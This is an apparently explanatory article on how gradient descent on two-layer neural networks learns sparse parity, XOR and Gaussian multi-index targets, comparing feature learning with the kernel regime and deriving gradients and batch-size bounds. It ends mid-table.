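# How gradient descent on a two-layer network separates a small signal from high-dimensional noise in a few steps

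## Labels that depend on a few of many directions

In feature learning, training changes a neural network's internal weights so that they respond to the properties of the input that matter for the prediction. In a common theoretical model, the input has very many coordinates, and the label depends on only a few of them or on a few fixed combinations of them. The network starts from random weights, which contain no information about which coordinates or combinations matter, so gradient descent has to turn the weights toward the relevant directions. Theorists study how many training steps and labelled examples this takes.

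Most of the mathematics concerns networks with a single hidden layer, the smallest in which the question arises. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) treats training such a network on Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on a few directions as the canonical setting of recent feature-learning theory.

### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes a vector x of d numbers and computes

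f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each of the m terms is a neuron, and m is the width. The vector wⱼ holds the neuron's first-layer weights, one per input coordinate, and wⱼ·x is the dot product. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The aⱼ are the second-layer weights. The bias bⱼ shifts the point at which the neuron switches on, and several analyses omit it. Some authors also divide the whole sum by m or √m, and this choice determines whether the network learns features.

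A loss function measures how far f(x) is from the label y, for example by the squared difference. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks B labelled examples, averages the gradient of the loss over them, and moves every weight a little way against that average:

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η · (average over the B examples of the gradient of the loss with respect to wⱼ).

Here η is the step size, B the batch size and T the number of steps. If every step uses fresh examples, the total number of examples is n = B·T.

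Each neuron's weight vector wⱼ starts in a random direction, and papers draw it in slightly different ways. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) draws each coordinate of wⱼ independently from a Gaussian with variance 1/d, so the vector has length close to 1. It also pairs neurons with opposite second-layer weights, which makes the starting output exactly zero. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) draws each vector uniformly from a small sphere. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) sets each coordinate to +1 or −1 by a coin flip.

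### Two test problems

The first standard problem is sparse parity. The input is a string of d independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k. With k = 2 the problem goes by the name XOR ("exclusive or"), because the label shows whether the two relevant signs differ:

| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
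| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Glasgow writes the label as −x₁x₂, which swaps the two classes and alters nothing else.

The problem is hard because neither relevant coordinate alone is correlated with the label. In the table, the label is +1 half the time whether x₁ is +1 or −1, and the same is true of x₂. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that for every k, the product over a wrong set of coordinates has zero correlation with the label, even if only one coordinate in the set is wrong. A nearly right guess therefore has no more correlation with the label than a completely wrong one.

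Identifying the right pair takes few examples but a large search. With d = 10,000 there are 49,995,000 possible pairs. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so checking every pair against thirty examples would usually leave only the right one. The search gets much harder as k grows.

The second standard problem is the Gaussian multi-index model. The coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians and the label is y = g(Ux), possibly with added noise. U is a matrix with k perpendicular unit rows, so Ux contains the projections of x onto k directions. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, call g the link function and the space spanned by the rows the index space. The case k = 1 is a single-index model. One example is phase retrieval, with g(z) = z², where the label depends on the size of the projection but not its sign. According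 to Bruna and Hsu, about dk/ε² samples are enough to recover the index space to within an error of ε, given unlimited computing time. The factor dk is roughly the number of free parameters in a choice of k directions in d dimensions.

*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) studies Gaussian XOR, which combines the two problems. The inputs are Gaussian and the label depends only on the sign of x₁x₂. With random-sign inputs, the four clusters are well separated. Gaussian points fill the whole plane, and about 15% of them lie within 0.1 of one of the two axes, where the label flips. A proof that relies on a gap between the classes therefore fails for Gaussian inputs.

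The signal directions are the k directions the label depends on, and the noise directions are all the others. The signal directions need not line up with the input coordinates. Glasgow's starting weights and training rule work the same way under any rotation of the input, so the result holds for random signs in any rotated basis.

### Signal part and noise part

Any weight vector w splits into a signal part, its projection onto the signal directions, and a noise part, which is everything left over. The input splits in the same way, and since the two subspaces are perpendicular,

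w·x = (signal part of w)·(signal part of x) + (noise part of w)·(noise part of x).

For parity and for Gaussian inputs, the second term is statistically independent of the label. A neuron with a large noise part responds mostly to irrelevant coordinates.

XOR needs a finer split. On random signs, four ReLU neurons reproduce the label exactly, up to a factor of 2:

σ(x₁+x₂) + σ(−x₁−x₂) − σ(x₁−x₂) − σ(−x₁+x₂) = |x₁+x₂| − |x₁−x₂| = 2x₁x₂.

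Neurons with a positive second-layer weight a should therefore point along the diagonal (1, 1) or its opposite, and neurons with a negative a along (1, −1) or its opposite. So Glasgow splits the signal part further, into a component along the diagonal that matches the sign of a and a component along the other diagonal. For example, if a neuron has a > 0 and its first two weights are (0.012, 0.004), the useful component is (0.008, 0.008) and the harmful one is (0.004, −0.004). Both lie in the plane of signal directions, but only the useful one should grow.

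Suppose w starts as a unit vector in a uniformly random direction, and let u be a unit vector in a signal direction. The overlap w·u, which is the cosine of the angle between them, measures the signal part of w along u. If we rotate the axes so that u is the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The overlap therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, with either sign.

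| d | Typical overlap with one signal direction | Share of squared length outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 99.9999% |

XOR has two signal directions, so at d = 10,000 the noise share is 99.98%. In the corresponding neuron, the signal term of w·x has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the noise term has a standard deviation of about 1. So the noise coordinates almost entirely determine whether the ReLU switches on for a given input.

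A random start is very unlikely to have a large overlap. The probability that the overlap exceeds t is at most 2·exp(−t²d/2). At d = 10,000, an overlap above 0.05 has a probability of less than 1 in 100,000, and an overlap above 0.5 is so unlikely that no network anyone could build would start with one. Barak and colleagues use the same kind of estimate to argue that SGD does not solve parity by random search, since a random start is close to a solution with a probability exponentially small in d.

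Training must then make the signal part of enough neurons longer than their noise part, using few steps and few examples. The ratio of the two lengths has to grow by a factor of about √d, which is 100 when d = 10,000. If each step grew the signal part by a constant factor and left the noise part unchanged, a number of steps proportional to log d would be enough. But in a finite batch, the label is always correlated by chance with the noise coordinates, and each step adds some of these correlations to the weights. Because there are nearly d noise coordinates, tiny errors in each can add up to more than the signal.

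Once the weights lie mostly along the k signal directions, the remaining problem is k-dimensional and the original dimension d hardly matters. Damian and colleagues measured the benefit by reusing a trained first layer for a new target, a polynomial of degree p in the same k directions, and retraining only the second layer. This takes about kᵖ new examples, regardless of d.

### The kernel regime

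The same network, under the same gradient descent, can also fit its training data while its first-layer weights hardly turn at all. This happens when the network is very wide and its output carries the factor 1/√m. With so many neurons, a minute change in each is enough to fit the data, and a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights describes the trained network well. With a superscript 0 for starting values and biases omitted,

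f(x) ≈ f⁰(x) + Σⱼ (aⱼ − aⱼ⁰) σ(wⱼ⁰·x) + Σⱼ aⱼ⁰ (wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)·x σ′(wⱼ⁰·x).

The right-hand side is linear in everything that training changes. The functions σ(wⱼ⁰·x) and σ′(wⱼ⁰·x)x depend only on the random start, so training amounts to linear regression on a fixed list of random features. In the limit of infinite width, this equals a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The similarity function, called the neural tangent kernel, does not depend on the data. This kind of training is often called "lazy training", as in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023).

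The kernel regime is the benchmark because it has the same architecture and algorithm but no movement of the first-layer weights, so the comparison isolates what feature learning adds. It is also a strong benchmark. Under suitable conditions on the initialization, its training error provably falls to zero exponentially fast, which no one has proved for networks in general.

Its weakness is the number of examples it needs. Three pieces of shorthand help to state that number. A quantity is O(d²) if it is at most some constant times d² for all large d. It is Θ(d²) if it is also at least some smaller positive constant times d². "Up to logarithmic factors", which papers mark with a tilde as in Õ(d), means ignoring multiplication by powers of log d. The ignored factors can be large, since (log d)⁴ is already about 7,200 at d = 10,000. The convention also varies between papers. In *Neural Networks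 Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the tilde hides any factor that grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of d.

On XOR, the kernel regime needs Θ(d²) examples. A kernel that comes from random directions treats all pairs of coordinates alike, so learning the product x₁x₂ means estimating a separate coefficient for each of the d(d−1)/2 products, which takes about as many examples as there are coefficients. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If the number of examples n is smaller than d² by a factor of even a small power of d, no kernel method with a rotation-symmetric kernel can beat the best linear function of the input. XOR has no correlation with any linear function, so the best linear function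 for it is a constant.

Their theorem does not cover random signs, but one in *Regularization Matters* (2018) by Wei, Lee and colleagues comes very close. Wei, Lee and colleagues rotated the XOR clusters by 45 degrees, so that label +1 sits at (±1, 0) and label −1 at (0, ±1), and filled the remaining d−2 coordinates with random signs. With n ≤ d² examples, every predictor the neural tangent kernel can produce from the data misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs. If a ReLU network has at least four neurons and minimises a weakly regularised loss, its error rate is at most of order √(d/n), so a large multiple of d examples is enough to make the error small.

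Glasgow points out that this comparison concerns the best possible setting of the weights, which no known efficient procedure is guaranteed to find. Glasgow's own theorem removes this limitation by showing that ordinary minibatch SGD, training both layers of a ReLU network at once, learns XOR from d examples up to logarithmic factors. A learner that treats all rotations alike cannot do better than that, so it cannot match the thirty examples of the exhaustive search. At d = 10,000, the two counts being compared are 100 million and 10,000, before constants and logarithms. However, the exponent on Glasgow's logarithm is an unspecified constant, and the theorem guarantees an advantage only once d is large enough.

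The gap widens for more complicated targets. For a polynomial of degree p in k directions, Damian and colleagues compare about dᵖ examples in the kernel regime with about d²k + dkᵖ for gradient descent that moves the first layer, provided the target's average matrix of second derivatives has rank k. With d = 1,000, k = 3 and p = 4, the totals are a trillion and roughly three million examples, ignoring constants.

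The most extreme case in Misiakiewicz and Montanari is a single-neuron target. For a smooth, bounded, increasing σ, gradient descent on a one-neuron network learns it from about d log d examples, while a very wide network in the kernel regime cannot drive the error to zero with any number of examples polynomial in d. Adding neurons therefore appears to make the network worse, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari attribute to the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. With 1/m instead, the weights have to move substantially to fit the data, however wide the network, and the obstruction disappears.

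## Working out the average gradient at a random start

Once the first-layer weights are free to move, gradient descent has to move the right ones. The population gradient, which is the gradient averaged over the whole data distribution, shows where the weights would go if there were no sampling error. For a single neuron with second-layer weight a, the chain rule gives

gradient = E[ℓ′(f(x), y) · a · σ′(w·x) · x].

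E is the average over the data, and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. When that output is zero, ℓ′ equals −y for the hinge loss, for half the squared error, and for the scaled logistic loss in Glasgow's analysis. A gradient step then adds η times the following vector to w:

push = a · E[y σ′(w·x) x].

Coordinate j of the average negative gradient is a times the average of y·xⱼ·σ′(w·x). This average can be nonzero even on a noise coordinate, because w·x contains the term wⱼxⱼ.

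### Parity with a power activation

The cleanest case is k-sparse parity with the activation σ(t) = tᵏ, which Kou and colleagues use. Number the coordinates so that y = x₁x₂…xₖ. Since σ′(t) = k·tᵏ⁻¹, coordinate j of the push is

a · k · E[x₁x₂…xₖ · xⱼ · (w·x)ᵏ⁻¹].

Multiplying out (w·x)ᵏ⁻¹ gives one term for every ordered list of k−1 coordinates, with repeats allowed. Each term is the product of the listed weights times the product of the listed signs. Because the signs of different coordinates are random and independent, the product of the listed signs averages to 1 if every coordinate in the list occurs an even number of times, and to 0 otherwise.

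If j is a noise coordinate, x₁x₂…xₖxⱼ is a product of k+1 different coordinates. A list must contain all k+1 of them to give a nonzero average, but it has only k−1 entries. The average gradient for a noise weight is therefore exactly zero, whatever the weights are.

If j is a signal coordinate, xⱼ appears twice and drops out, because xⱼ² = 1. That leaves k−1 different coordinates, and a list of k−1 entries can match them by naming each exactly once. There are (k−1)! such lists, so

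push on wⱼ = a · k! · (product of the other k−1 signal weights).

This push makes |wⱼ| larger if a has the same sign as the product of all k signal weights, and smaller otherwise. The condition is the same for every j, so a neuron's signal weights start out either all growing or all shrinking. A randomly initialized neuron has a one-half chance of being the growing kind, which Kou and colleagues call a good neuron.

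For k = 2, η = 0.1 and the neuron from the earlier example, with a = 1 and signal weights (0.012, 0.004), the push is (0.008, 0.024). One step moves the signal weights to (0.0128, 0.0064). The useful component along the diagonal grows from (0.008, 0.008) to (0.0096, 0.0096), and the harmful one shrinks from (0.004, −0.004) to (0.0032, −0.0032).

The push is much weaker for larger k. A neuron of length 1 has signal weights of about 1/√d, so the push is about k!·d^(−(k−1)/2). At d = 10,000 that is 0.02 for k = 2, 0.0006 for k = 3 and 0.000024 for k = 4. Any nonzero push separates signal from noise when the average gradient is exact, but with a finite batch the push must exceed the sampling error.

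The push on noise weights is exactly zero because the exponent matches k. With σ(t) = tᵏ⁺² instead, the lists have k+1 entries, just enough to match, and the push on a noise weight becomes a·(k+2)!·wⱼ·w₁w₂…wₖ. For a neuron of length 1, this is smaller than the push on a signal weight by a factor of order d. So a mismatched activation gives the noise weights a small gradient, and choosing the matched one requires knowing k. Kou and colleagues list extending their method to ReLU and sigmoid activations among its open difficulties.

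### XOR with ReLU

The derivative of ReLU is 1 when w·x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so there is no power to multiply out. Glasgow uses a symmetry of the data instead. Write x = z + ξ, where z holds the two signal coordinates and ξ the noise coordinates. Flipping both signal signs leaves the label x₁x₂ unchanged, so z + ξ and −z + ξ are equally likely and have the same label. Together they contribute, on average,

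½ · a · y · [σ′(w·ξ + w·z) − σ′(w·ξ − w·z)] · z

to the push on the signal weights.

If |w·ξ| is larger than |w·z|, the noise term alone determines whether the neuron is on. Both inputs of the pair then give the same σ′, so the bracket is zero. If |w·ξ| is smaller, the neuron is on for one input of the pair and off for the other, and the bracket equals the sign of w·z. So only samples in which the signal term can switch the neuron contribute.

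Samples in which the signal term can switch the neuron are rare. The noise term w·ξ is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so it behaves like a Gaussian whose standard deviation is about the length of w. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 falls within a small distance t of zero with probability about √(2/π)·t ≈ 0.8t. For the example neuron, scaled to length 1, |w·z| is 0.016 when x₁ = x₂ and 0.008 when they differ, so the signal term can switch the neuron in about 1.3% and 0.6% of those samples, respectively. Averaged over random starts at d = 10,000, the fraction is 0.9%, and the other 99% of samples cancel in pairs.

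To get the push, take the inputs with x₁ = x₂, which have label +1 and make up half of the data. For these, z is (1, 1) or its opposite, and sign(w·z)·z is the same vector in both cases. Multiplying the pieces gives

a · ½ · ½ · 0.8 · (w₁ + w₂)/‖w‖ · (1, 1),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The component of w along the diagonal is (w₁ + w₂)/2 · (1, 1), so this contribution is 0.4·a/‖w‖ times that component. The inputs with x₁ ≠ x₂ give the same expression for the other diagonal, with a minus sign because their label is −1. In total,

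push on the signal weights ≈ (1/√(2π)) · (|a|/‖w‖) · (useful component − harmful component),

and 1/√(2π) is about 0.4. A negative a swaps the roles of the two diagonals, which is why the formula contains |a|.

The useful component grows in proportion to its own size, because the signal switches a neuron's state twice as often when the neuron's signal weight is twice as large. The harmful component shrinks at the same rate. Glasgow starts every neuron with |a| = ‖w‖, and these stay nearly equal during this stage, so each step multiplies the useful component by about 1 + 0.4η and the harmful one by about 1 − 0.4η.

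We can treat a noise weight wᵢ the same way, by pairing each input with the one in which only xᵢ is flipped. The pair contributes only if the rest of w·x lies within |wᵢ| of zero. Such inputs have label +1 almost exactly as often as −1, so their contributions nearly cancel. The remainder comes from the signal term, which moves w·x away from zero by 0.016 under one label and 0.008 under the other. If w·ξ were exactly Gaussian, each noise weight of the example neuron would shrink at a relative rate of about 0.00002, compared with 0.4 for the signal components.

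The Gaussian approximation needs weights that are spread over many coordinates. If a neuron had a single noise weight of 1 and no others, |w·ξ| would always equal 1, and a small signal term could never switch the neuron. Glasgow shows that a random start is spread out enough with overwhelming probability. But the approximation's error can be of order 1/√d, as large as the switching probability, so for an initial stretch of training the proof guarantees only a constant fraction of the full growth rate. That fraction is below 10⁻⁴⁰ in Glasgow's formula, so the theorem applies only at astronomically large d, and at d = 10,000 only the Gaussian calculation supports the rate of 0.4.

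The growth law also fails once the signal part of w is about as long as the noise part, because the switching probability is then no longer proportional to |w·z|.

### Parity with ReLU and the Fourier gap

For ReLU networks and general k, Barak and colleagues write the average gradient in terms of Fourier coefficients. A function's Fourier coefficient on a set S of coordinates is the average of the function multiplied by the product of the signs in S, so it measures how strongly the function correlates with the parity of S.

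The product y·xⱼ contains the other k−1 signal coordinates if j is a signal coordinate, and k+1 coordinates if j is a noise coordinate. So the push on a weight is *a* times a coefficient of the neuron's on/off state, σ′(w·x), of order k−1 for a signal weight and k+1 for a noise weight. The two kinds of weight can be told apart if these coefficients differ in size.

Barak and colleagues begin with a neuron whose weights all equal 1, with d odd. It is on exactly when most of the coordinates are +1, so its on/off state is (1 + Maj(x))/2, where Maj(x) is the sign held by the majority. The Fourier coefficients of majority depend only on the number s of coordinates in the set. They are zero for even s, and for odd s their size is

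[C((d−1)/2, (s−1)/2) / C(d−1, s−1)] · C(d−1, (d−1)/2) / 2ᵈ⁻¹,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For even k, dividing the coefficient of order k−1 by the one of order k+1 leaves a simple ratio, (d−k)/(k−1). With a = 1 and d = 10,001, the pushes are:

| k | Push on a signal weight (size) | Push on a noise weight (size) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9,999 |
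| 4 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3,332 |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1,999 |

We can also check the XOR calculation against the row for k = 2. The neuron in that row has length 100 and both its signal weights are 1, so the growth law predicts a push of 0.4/100 = 0.004 on each signal weight. The exact formula gives 0.00399.

Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two kinds of coefficient the Fourier gap. For majority, they prove that it is at least 0.03·(d−1)^(−(k−1)/2) whenever d ≥ 4k. The ratio between the pushes stays large as k grows, but the gap shrinks by a factor of order d each time k rises by 2. If the batch is large enough to resolve the gap, one gradient is enough to identify the whole relevant set, although a single ReLU neuron cannot represent the parity.

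The result carries over from all-ones weights to any start with weights of +1 and −1. The products wᵢxᵢ are again independent random signs, so the neuron computes their majority. Each coefficient is multiplied by the product of the weights in its set, which is +1 or −1, so its size stays the same. A bias between −1 and 1 doesn't change the result, because a sum of an odd number of signs is an odd whole number and so is at least 1 away from zero.

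Odd k of at least 3 is an exception. Both k−1 and k+1 are then even, so every coefficient involved is zero and the population gradient is zero for both signal and noise weights. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, this happens at any starting weights. A bias large enough to change the neuron's on/off state for some inputs removes the symmetry that causes it.

It is less clear how far the Fourier gap extends to Gaussian starting weights. Barak and colleagues proved their theorem only for starting weights of ±1 and left lower bounds for other starts as an open problem. During training, they measured gaps within a small constant factor of the majority function's.

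For long parities, the choice of start matters a lot. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that if w is Gaussian and the neuron has no bias, the average squared coefficient on a set of s coordinates is below 6·exp(−s/4). They write the square as an average over two independent inputs x and x′, and average over w first. The probability that the neuron is on for both inputs depends only on x·x′, so they expand it in powers of x·x′. Powers below s contribute nothing because they have too few factors to match all s coordinates, and the remaining powers add up to an exponentially small amount.

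For the full parity of 101 coordinates, this bound puts the typical coefficient below 0.00001, while a neuron with ±1 weights has a coefficient of 0.04 on the same set. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows a similar difference in training when the parity covers all but a constant number of the coordinates. SGD on a two-layer ReLU network reaches perfect accuracy from a ±1 start, but gradient descent with the correlation loss and limited numerical precision fails from a Gaussian start.

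This doesn't rule out Gaussian starts for sparse parity. The coefficient can never exceed 1, so the bound of 2.8 at s = 3 doesn't restrict it.

### Gaussian inputs and the label-weighted covariance matrix

For Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation, a single expansion covers every label of the form y = g(Ux). Zhang and colleagues take an activation with σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) = 1, so that it looks like t²/2 near zero, and start all neurons at a very small length. Then w·x is small, σ′(w·x) is approximately w·x, and the push becomes

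−a · E[ℓ′(0, y) (w·x) x] = −a · Σw, with Σ = E[ℓ′(0, y) x xᵀ].

Σ is the label-weighted covariance matrix. Its (i, j) entry is the average of xᵢxⱼ, with each sample weighted by a number that depends on its label. When the loss is half the squared error, the weight is −y, so −Σ = E[y x xᵀ].

In the first stage of training, the gradient for each neuron is its weight vector w multiplied by a fixed matrix. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. Zhang and colleagues choose the weight decay and the step size so that the old vector cancels and each step replaces w with a multiple of Σw.

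This matrix has rank at most k, which means that it sends every vector into a space of at most k dimensions. To see why, rotate the axes so that the first k coordinates are the signal directions, and write q = ℓ′(0, y), which depends only on those k coordinates:

- For a signal coordinate i and a noise coordinate j, the entry is E[q·xᵢ]·E[xⱼ], which is zero because xⱼ has mean zero.
- For two different noise coordinates, the entry is E[q]·E[xᵢ]·E[xⱼ], which is also zero.
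- For a noise coordinate with itself, the entry is E[q]·E[xⱼ²] = E[q]. Zhang and colleagues assume that this is zero. With the squared error, subtracting the average from the labels achieves it.

Only the k × k block for the signal directions remains. Without the assumption in the last item, Σ would also contain a multiple of the identity matrix, which rescales all directions equally.

With the label y = x₁x₂, the matrix E[y x xᵀ] has a 1 in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by w gives (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0). For a neuron with positive a, this is the useful component of w minus the harmful one. This is the same formula as for ReLU on random signs, with a different constant, and here the average gradient on the noise weights is zero.

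The rank can also be lower than k, and then the method misses directions. For y = x₁x₂x₃, every entry of the matrix is zero, because multiplying y by any two coordinates leaves at least one coordinate with an odd power, and the product averages to zero. The signal in the gradient then has to come from higher-order terms of the activation, such as the tᵏ that Kou and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues assume that the rank is exactly k.

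Changing the loss can sometimes restore the rank, because ℓ′(0, y) acts as a transformation of the label. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the target h(x₁) + h(x₂), where h(t) is proportional to t⁴ − 6t² + 3. Its matrix is zero with the squared error, but the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, gives a matrix they can use.

If σ′(0) is not zero, the push has another part that points along E[y x] and does not depend on w. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* derives both parts for a start where every layer is small and each later layer is much smaller than the one before. The part along E[y x] is zero for XOR and longer parities. For other targets, first fitting the best linear predictor removes it.

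Over many small steps without weight decay, the component of w along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes by a factor exp(cλt), where t is the training time and c is a random number that differs between neurons and can have either sign. Components with large negative eigenvalues therefore also grow, in neurons with negative c. In XOR, this makes some neurons turn toward one diagonal and others toward the other. The same derivation applies to deeper networks, with x replaced by the output of the previous layer.

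### Why the neurons evolve almost independently

These calculations treat one neuron at a time, although the network has m neurons and a single loss. The other neurons affect a neuron's gradient only through ℓ′(f(x), y), because f(x) is the sum over all m neurons. When f(x) is close to zero, ℓ′ is close to −y, which doesn't depend on the weights, so each neuron's gradient barely depends on the other neurons.

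There are several ways to arrange this. Kou and colleagues use the correlation loss 1 − y·f(x), for which ℓ′ equals −y whatever the output is, so the neurons never interact. Damian and colleagues use a paired start, which makes the initial output zero, so the first gradient is exact for the hinge, squared and logistic losses. With a small start, the output stays small until the neurons have grown.

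With the logistic loss and a small start, Glasgow has to show that the remaining interaction does not overwhelm the signal. The difference between ℓ′(f(x), y) and −y is tanh(f(x)/2), or about half the output. Bounding the effect of this difference on the whole gradient at once gives an error of at most 2|a| times the average of |a|·‖w‖ over all neurons.

That bound is too weak for the signal weights. If d = 10,000 and every neuron has length 0.1 and |a| = 0.1, the bound is 0.02|a|, while the push on the signal weights is about 0.4 · 0.01 · |a| = 0.004|a|.

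A much better bound comes from pairing z + ξ with −z + ξ again and looking only at the two signal coordinates. There are two cases:

- In about 99% of samples, the signal term does not switch the neuron. The errors from the two inputs then cancel, except for the difference between f(z + ξ) and f(−z + ξ). The two inputs have the same noise part, so this difference comes only from the neurons' signal weights, which are about 1/√d of their total length.
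- In the remaining 1% or so, the signal term does switch the neuron, and the errors do not cancel. But the fraction of such samples is itself of order 1/√d.

Both contributions therefore carry the factor 1/√d that makes the signal push small. Glasgow's bound on the error in the signal coordinates is

|a| · O(log² d) · (average of |a|·‖w_s‖ + (average of |a|·‖w‖) · ‖w_s‖/‖w‖),

where w_s is the signal part of a neuron's weights, the averages run over all neurons, and the final ratio belongs to the neuron in question. In the numerical example, the expression in brackets is about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the signal push per unit of |a|.

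The factor log² d is about 85 at d = 10,000, which would cancel this advantage. The starting length has to be small enough to offset this factor, so Glasgow sets it to 1/(log d)ᶜ for a large constant C. The push then exceeds the error for every neuron whose useful component is at least 100 times the average of |a|·‖w_s‖, and a substantial fraction of neurons meet this condition. The guarantee does not cover neurons that start with an unusually small useful component.

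## Choosing a batch size that keeps sampling error below the signal

Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples instead of the whole data distribution adds an error to every coordinate. The batch must be large enough that these errors do not obscure the gradient on the signal weights, which is about 1/√d for XOR and d^(−(k−1)/2) for k-sparse parity. The required batch size depends heavily on whether we compare the error with the signal one coordinate at a time or sum over all coordinates first.

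### One coordinate

For XOR with d = 10,000 and a typical ReLU neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 and a = 1, the growth law from the last section gives a population push of about 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.004 on a signal weight. A single example contributes y·σ′(w·x)·xⱼ to the push on coordinate j, which is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, nearly 180 times the signal. Averaging over B independent examples divides this standard deviation by √B, so the sampling error equals the signal at B = πd, or about 31,000.

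An error as large as the signal is still too large, and it has to stay small in many places at once. Bernstein's inequality gives the probability of a bad error. If each of B independent terms has variance v and lies within M of its mean, then

P(|average − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−B·t² / (2v + 2Mt/3)).

Here v = 1/2 and M is about 1. Suppose we want the error to be at most half the signal, so t = 0.002. The bound is then close to 2·exp(−B·t²), so with a batch of 1.3 million examples, the probability that the error exceeds t is at most about 1% for one coordinate of one neuron at one step.

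The union bound extends this to the whole run. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With m = 100 neurons, d = 10,000 coordinates and T = 100 steps there are 100 million events, so each may fail with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰. Because the bound falls exponentially in B, this raises the batch only from 1.3 million to 5.9 million. In general the batch has to be about

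B ≈ (2v/t²) · log(2mdT/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability that anything fails. Since t is proportional to 1/√d, B is proportional to d·log(mdT/δ). In this example the constant and the logarithm together multiply d by about 600.

Many proofs use Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the terms but not their variance. For this ReLU neuron, that loosens the bound by a factor of 2. Glasgow's bound for XOR is of this type. With a batch of at least d·log²d, the squared error in any one coordinate is at most a²·log²d/B, except with a probability that falls faster than any power of 1/d.

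### The batch size for sparse parity

With the activation σ(t) = tᵏ, a single example contributes a·k·(w·x)ᵏ⁻¹·y·xⱼ, which is usually of order ‖w‖ᵏ⁻¹ but can be far larger. If every xᵢ matches the sign of wᵢ and the weights have equal size, w·x equals √d·‖w‖. Using this worst case as the range in Hoeffding's inequality would give a batch size of order d^(2(k−1)), the square of what is needed.

Kou and colleagues avoid this by truncation. They fix a cutoff γ equal to ‖w‖ times √(2·log(16B/δ)) and replace an example's contribution by zero whenever |w·x| exceeds γ. The argument has three parts:

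- The truncated terms are at most kγᵏ⁻¹ in size, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about kγᵏ⁻¹/√B, up to logarithms.
- Truncation changes the mean very little. The probability of exceeding γ is at most δ/(8B), which more than makes up for the large values it removes.
- With probability at least 1 − δ/8, no example in the batch exceeds γ at all, so the truncated average and the real one are the same number.

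A union bound over neurons, coordinates and steps then puts the error in every coordinate below

‖w‖ᵏ⁻¹ · Õ(1/√B + d^((k−3)/2)/B).

The push on a signal weight is k!·d^(−(k−1)/2)·‖w‖ᵏ⁻¹ at the start. The factor ‖w‖ᵏ⁻¹ cancels, and the first error term is smaller than the push once the batch size B exceeds d^(k−1), up to logarithms. The second term requires a batch size of only about d^(k−2), so the first term determines B.

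When ‖w‖ = 1, w·x is nearly a standard Gaussian, and we can calculate the batch size B at which the standard error of one gradient coordinate equals the expected gradient on a signal weight. With k relevant coordinates, this happens at B = d for k = 2, 0.75·d² for k = 3 and 0.42·d³ for k = 4. At d = 10,000, those batches contain 10,000, 75 million and 420 billion examples, before any safety margin. Each additional relevant coordinate multiplies the batch size by roughly d.

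The logarithms in the proved condition are much larger than they need to be. For k = 2, d = 10,000, m = T = 100 and δ = 0.01, the condition requires more than a billion examples, times an unspecified constant. Part of the excess comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses log(8/δ) where Hoeffding's inequality needs only the square root of that. Kou and colleagues got test accuracy above 97% in experiments with batches of 64 for k = 2 and d = 8, and of 256 for k = 3 and d = 16.

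Their training rule is designed for this kind of error bound. Each step uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate and sets to zero any coordinate whose gradient is smaller in magnitude than a threshold of 0.1·k!. At their ±1 initialization, the population gradient has magnitude k! on each signal weight and is zero on each noise weight. If the sampling error is below the threshold in every coordinate, every noise coordinate therefore receives an update of exactly zero. With high probability, the batch then produces the same update as the population gradient in every coordinate at every step, so sampling error does not accumulate.

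The rule's drawback is that it depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the input would spread the signal over many coordinates, and the threshold could then remove it along with the noise. Kou and colleagues list unknown coordinate systems as a limitation.

### All directions at once

Ordinary gradient descent has no threshold, so the errors in all the noise coordinates stay in the weights. For the ReLU neuron above, the length of the error vector is about 0.7·√(d/B), while the length of the population push on the two signal weights together is about 0.4·√(2/d), or 0.0056 at d = 10,000.

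| Batch size B | Error in one coordinate (signal: 0.004) | Length of the whole error vector (signal: 0.0056) |
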